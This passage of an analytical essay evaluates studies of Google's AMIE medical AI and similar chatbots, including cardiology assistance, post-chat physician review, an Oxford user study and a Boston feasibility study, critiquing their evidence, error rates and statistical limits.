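*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), which Natarajan co-authored, fixed this problem. Two general cardiologists from a group of nine assessed each of 107 real patients from past records, and one of the two, chosen at random, had AMIE's help. Both could see the original scans as well as the written reports. Heart specialists, who did not know which assessments were assisted, preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and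 rated the rest as ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones.

This is better evidence of usefulness than another comparison of AMIE against doctors, because the cases were real and the baseline was what doctors would do alone. The improvement was mainly in planning care and ordering tests. The specialists saw no clear difference in diagnosis or in deciding whom to refer.

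The adaptation took little effort. For the earlier version, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024) describes trying several setups on five patients and letting a specialist pick the best. In the chosen setup, AMIE was given four worked examples, drafted an answer, searched the web for guidelines, and then criticized and revised its draft.

But in 6.5% of the 107 cases, the cardiologist using AMIE reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant. This figure includes only the hallucinations that the doctors noticed. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that the scan report did not mention, then withdrew the claim when the doctor asked about it. O'Sullivan and colleagues write that they "do not consider LLMs ready for safe deployment", but they also claim evidence that these models improve "clinical care overall". The first statement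 is more reliable because the study did not change any patient's care.

### Review by a physician after the conversation

The original AMIE gave the actors possible diagnoses, which in real care is a job for licensed professionals. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) redesigned it to leave that step to a doctor. Their version, g-AMIE (for "guardrailed"), takes the patient's history but gives no individual diagnosis or advice. A separate part of the system checks each reply and rewrites any that contains advice. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A doctor doesn't have to watch the chat live, but later reads and edits these and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up.

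The team tested the arrangement on 60 scripted cases. Actors played each one three times, with g-AMIE, with a PCP early in their career, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to withhold advice and write the same kind of note. More experienced PCPs then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had produced them, and independent physicians rated the outcome. Vedadi and colleagues report these results:

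| Measure | g-AMIE | PCPs | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |

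Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that these results "should not be interpreted to mean that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians". None of the clinicians had trained for this way of working. Doctors learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions and to share it, so a rule against giving advice conflicts with their habits. Engineers designed g-AMIE to follow the rule. The warning is right, and the paper's own abstract ends with a similar one, that the study probably underestimates clinicians.

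The results are less encouraging on whether the review makes patients safer, which matters more than who won. The reviewing doctors' edits did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of cases, and made them worse in 21.7%. Independent physicians approved of the reviewing doctor's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and their usual complaint was that the doctor had not edited the notes properly. Perhaps the notes were already good and needed little editing. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the usual ways of judging medical notes work poorly on notes written by AI. A cleaner test would be to plant known errors in the notes and count how many the doctors catch.

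Reviewing also took doctors about 60% of the time a PCP had needed for a whole text consultation in the original AMIE study, and they found it mentally tiring, partly because g-AMIE's notes were so long. At 60%, a 20-minute consultation would take 12 minutes to review. The doctor with 10,000 patients whom Natarajan imagined in 2026 would then need a full working year to review one consultation per patient.

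Another risk is delay. g-AMIE must withhold referrals along with other advice, so a patient who should go straight to a hospital may have to wait until a doctor opens the note. In interviews, reviewing doctors complained that the system gave them too little flexibility to escalate care or contact the patient directly. Any real service would need an exception for emergencies.

### What actors cannot show

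The people who played patients in the original AMIE study were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners. They had practice in such exams and knew their scripts. An ordinary patient may not mention a stiff neck, either because they don't realize it matters or because their headache hurts more.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much ordinary users affect the outcome when they consult a language model. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The team randomly assigned them to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would, which for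 most was a search engine or a trusted health website.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming the condition.

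In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in nearly the same way, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

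These findings do not transfer directly to AMIE. The three models date from 2024 and weren't designed to interview patients, and the volunteers weren't ill. AMIE asks follow-up questions, which should draw out some of the information users leave out. But AMIE's diagnostic score came from a form it filled in after the chat, so the score did not measure whether the patient understood what AMIE had told them.

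Bean and colleagues also replaced the volunteers with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a problem for AMIE's developers, who use AI patients to train the system and compare versions of it. Natarajan treats simulation as only the first stage of testing, but it can mislead developers about which version to take to the next stage.

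Trained actors are a better check than AI patients, and untrained volunteers would be better still. Google could repeat the Oxford experiment with AMIE in place of the chatbots. The original experiment collected its data in less than two months and put no patients at risk.

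## What studies with real patients have shown

Natarajan's team first tried AMIE on real patients between April and November 2025, at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Natarajan led the study jointly with four others. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which was released as a preprint in March 2026 and published in *The Lancet* that October. It was a single-arm feasibility study, meaning a small study with no control group. The results are good evidence that AMIE can interview patients under close supervision without obvious problems, but they are poor evidence that it matches doctors, and they can't show whether it improved anyone's care.

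### How the Boston study worked

The patients had booked an urgent appointment about a single complaint. Up to five days beforehand, they chatted with AMIE by text from their own computers. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarized its understanding so that they could correct it, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. It also drew up a plan of tests and treatment, which the researchers hid from both patients and PCPs. No patient was treated according to AMIE's plan, so the study provides little evidence about whether following one is safe.

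A supervising doctor watched each chat live, on a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Seven internists did this work. The researchers told them to make a safety stop, meaning to interrupt the conversation, if any of four things happened:

1. The supervisor feared that the patient might immediately harm themselves or someone else.
2. The chat caused the patient significant distress.
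3. The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
4. The patient asked to end the session.

After the chat, the supervisor stayed on the call to answer questions and correct any mistakes. The patient's primary care doctor, who was never the supervisor, got the transcript and a summary before the appointment. All this is close to the safety stage that Natarajan described in June 2024. The team also began with a pilot of ten patients, then paused recruiting while hospital staff read every transcript.

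The study's entry rules kept out many of the patients with whom a chatbot is most likely to make mistakes. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone whose medical record did not list English as their primary language. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, but a patient in an Indian village is far more likely to have a phone.

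The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by telephone to take part. Of these, 114 started a chat and 100 finished one. Two of the 100 did not attend their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. About half of the 98 were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits.

Most of the 14 unfinished chats ended because of technical failures or departures from the study's rules. Two ended because the patients wanted to discuss ineligible problems, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, although the clinic's records gave an eligible complaint as the reason for each visit. The researchers removed both from the study. A public service could not rely on booking records to keep such patients away, and at a rate of two in 114, there would be about 175 in every 10,000.

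After 50 chats, the team also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model AMIE ran on, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, because limited capacity on the research computers had made AMIE slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected "only minimal" loss of performance. They may well be right, but the study therefore tested two versions of AMIE on about 50 patients each.

### No safety stops

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 completed chats for safety reasons. If AMIE often alarmed patients or gave plainly dangerous advice, a doctor watching the screen would probably have caught it, so this is evidence against frequent, obvious failures.

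According to the preprint, supervisors made remarks to three patients without stopping the chats. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. The journal version appears to count more such cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a report on the *Lancet* paper, reports that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats, including one in which AMIE made up a statement.

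Two of the three remarks in the preprint concerned emergencies, which are what a supervisor is there for, so *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) goes too far in saying that AMIE operated "without a single safety intervention". At a rate of six corrections in 100 chats, there would be 600 in 10,000. Most might be trivial, like a wrong date, but without a supervisor someone else would have to find the important ones.

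Zero stops in 100 chats also doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If AMIE needs stopping in a fraction *p* of chats, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

- If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 37%, so a system that needed stopping once in every hundred chats would often have come through the Boston study with a clean record.
- If *p* is 3%, the chance is just under 5%.

By the usual 95% standard, the study is compatible with any rate of stops up to about 3%. Natarajan imagined a doctor caring for 10,000 people, and if each of them had one chat a year, a 3% rate would mean roughly 300 stops a year. The true rate could be far lower, but 100 chats are too few to tell. For either of the two models alone, with 50 chats, the upper limit is nearly 6%. To bring that limit down to one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 chats in a row without a stop, with one unchanged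 version of AMIE and with patients like those who will use it.

The criteria also depend on what a supervisor can notice during a conversation. If AMIE left a serious disease off its list and the patient seemed content, the supervisor might see nothing wrong. A patient might also feel reassured and skip the appointment. That does not seem to have happened in Boston, where two patients missed their appointments. One was outside Massachusetts and so could not legally have the video visit, and the other had recovered. According to their records, both later saw a PCP and came to no harm. But every patient had just spoken to a supervising doctor, who could have corrected any false reassurance.

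### Diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's suggestions. Two of them then compared AMIE's list with that diagnosis, counting a very close suggestion as a match. AMIE had ranked the final diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), in the top three for 73 (75%) and in the top seven for 88 (90%).

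Headlines and summaries tend to quote the 90% figure, but a list of seven possible causes is of limited use to a patient, who still does not know what to do after reading it. The list is more useful to a doctor, who can rule out most of the causes and may find one they had not considered.

The final diagnoses are also a less reliable standard for judging AMIE's accuracy than they sound. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, which was usually the PCP's judgment about a complaint that might have cleared up anyway. The PCP had received AMIE's list before the appointment. If AMIE suggested a sinus infection and the PCP recorded that diagnosis after reading the list, AMIE was counted as correct partly because it had influenced the doctor. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. That difference could simply reflect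 that untested complaints are often easier to diagnose. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the tested group, so influence on the PCPs can't explain most of the result.

Eight internists rated AMIE's and the PCPs' diagnoses and plans without being told whose they were. The researchers took the PCPs' versions from the medical records. To hide the source, they cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had a Gemini model put the plans into the same format. Raters guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe, but they rated the PCPs' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

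*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes AMIE and the primary care physicians as "on par" overall, but the comparison is too weak to support that claim.

The PCPs could examine the patient and read the medical records, and AMIE could do neither. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam mention this to explain why the PCPs' plans were more practical, and they are probably right. A doctor who knows that a patient had a scan last month won't order another. This difference in information also makes the ties hard to interpret. AMIE may have made up for what it didn't know by reasoning better than the doctors, or most of the complaints may have been simple enough that the extra information hardly mattered.

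The PCPs could also read AMIE's transcript, so the raters were often comparing AMIE with a doctor who had already had its help. PCPs returned surveys for 60 visits and had read the transcript or summary for 44 of them. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of those 44 visits. To learn how AMIE compares with doctors, researchers would need some PCPs who never saw its work.

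The doctors were at a disadvantage too. AMIE wrote a complete plan for the study, while the PCPs' plans came from their routine notes, which leave out much of what doctors tell patients. "PCP" also covers several kinds of clinician here. Of the 100 patients who finished a chat, 62 were due to see a fully qualified physician, 26 a resident (a doctor still in training) and 12 a nurse practitioner.

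As in the study of disease management, the researchers did not decide in advance how large a shortfall would be acceptable. With only 98 patients, a modest gap in safety could easily go unnoticed, particularly if it came from a few bad plans among many ordinary ones. All eight raters were co-authors of the paper. Blinding partly protects against favoritism, but independent raters would have been better.

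### What patients and doctors thought of it

Most patients rated AMIE well for politeness and for explaining things clearly. In interviews with 20 of them, many called it empathetic, and some found it less intimidating than a doctor. But fewer than half rated it favorably for being honest and trustworthy, and fewer than half said they trusted it to keep their information confidential. On each question, most of the remaining patients chose the neutral answer, which seems reasonable after one conversation, and few rated it badly.

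Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam nevertheless report that "patients' trust in AI increased". The questionnaire they used measures general attitudes to AI, such as how useful people think it is and how much it worries them. These attitudes improved after the chat, and the improvement lasted until after the appointment. But a person can become more hopeful about AI in general without believing what AMIE just told them, and for medical advice it matters more whether they believe it. The patients also filled in the questionnaire after a doctor had gone over the chat with them and corrected its errors, so some of their goodwill may be due to the doctor.

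PCPs who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, somewhat unhelpful in four and somewhat harmful in one. Those 33 visits are about a third of all 98, since many PCPs did not return the survey and others had not had a chance to read the transcript. In interviews, the ten PCPs who had seen the most study patients compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student and said that patients arrived with their thoughts better organized. This left more of the visit for discussing what to do.

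Google promoted these impressions in a blog post announcing the *Lancet* paper, titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The word "could" is fair because, although patients and doctors described better conversations, they were comparing them with their memories of other visits, and the patients had volunteered to try a chatbot. Nobody measured how good conversations were for patients who had not used AMIE.

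The supervisors were also positive, though more guarded. They called AMIE a "resident-level tool" that works best under clear supervision. They worried that it might get the urgency of a case wrong, reinforce anxious patients' fears, or lead a doctor to settle too early on the wrong diagnosis. None of these problems would necessarily trigger a safety stop.

Yesil, a physician who founded a health AI company and had no part in the study, reads it more cautiously than Google does. Yesil thinks the study supports using AMIE to take histories before a visit under strict supervision but "does not establish clinical equivalence or autonomous decision-making". That is the right reading of the comparison with PCPs. Yesil also expects such tools to "trim documentation burdens", which is plausible, but the Boston study did not measure time spent on paperwork.

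### Doctors' time and the need for a control group

The study's arrangement cannot relieve a shortage of doctors. One doctor supervised each chat from beginning to end, and the patient then saw another doctor as usual. Supervisors also had to help some patients log in and share their screens, and older patients often needed long sessions. Some PCPs complained that the transcript arrived at the wrong moment and made them review the same patient twice. Live supervision is reasonable for a first test, but a permanent service with it would use more of doctors' time than ordinary care, unless the later appointments became much shorter. Having a doctor review the conversation afterwards, as in the g-AMIE experiment with actors, would save some of that time, but nobody tried this in Boston.

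Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam accept that the study "does not support quantitative claims on the efficacy" of AMIE because it had no control group. Yet they end their post by saying that the study provides evidence that conversational AI can be "safe and helpful". The evidence for "helpful" is people's own statements that it was.

Researchers in China have run a larger and better-designed test of a different chatbot, PreA, which interviews patients before they see a specialist. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes this trial, which randomly assigned 2,138 people at two centers to use the chatbot or not. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, over a quarter less than the 4.41 minutes without it. Patients rated ease of communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without it.

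Because the groups were randomized, PreA is the most likely cause of these differences. The Boston study can't support a similar claim about AMIE. The result may not apply to American primary care, where visits are much longer. The comparison also favored PreA in one respect, because specialists judged its reports against control reports that gave only the patient's age and sex. A shorter consultation is an improvement only if the doctor still diagnoses the patient correctly.

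Google's nationwide randomized study with Included Health, an American remote-care company, could give AMIE's developers a proper comparison. Remote care also avoids one of the problems in Boston, because a clinician on a video call can't examine the patient by touch either. Patients from across the country would be more varied than those of one academic clinic.

Random assignment won't be enough if the study is small or measures the wrong things. Suppose ordinary remote care misses something serious in 1% of visits, and using AMIE would double this to 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The total would be about 46 times the number of patients who finished a chat in Boston. A trial that mainly measured satisfaction could use far fewer patients, but it could appear successful while missing the harm. The most useful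 results would be missed diagnoses, emergency visits in the following weeks, and the total time doctors spent, including supervision. If supervisors correct AMIE's mistakes during the trial, the results will apply to AMIE with a supervisor, and the researchers should report how often supervisors made corrections.

### Research system and products

Google still treats AMIE as research. In August 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) introduced a version that can hold video consultations. The team had tested it only in simulated settings. Video could show some of what the text chats in Boston could not, such as a rash or a patient's labored breathing, but the 100 chats in Boston did not test this new version.

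Google develops its commercial and developer products separately from this research. On 3 December 2026, it launched MedGemma 2, an open model that can read health records and medical literature (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*). The model is meant for developers who build clinical tools, not for patients to consult directly. The launch was a company decision and does not show what Natarajan considers ready for patients. A hospital that buys a tool built on MedGemma 2 should ask for a study of that tool performing its intended task, because the Boston results do not cover it.
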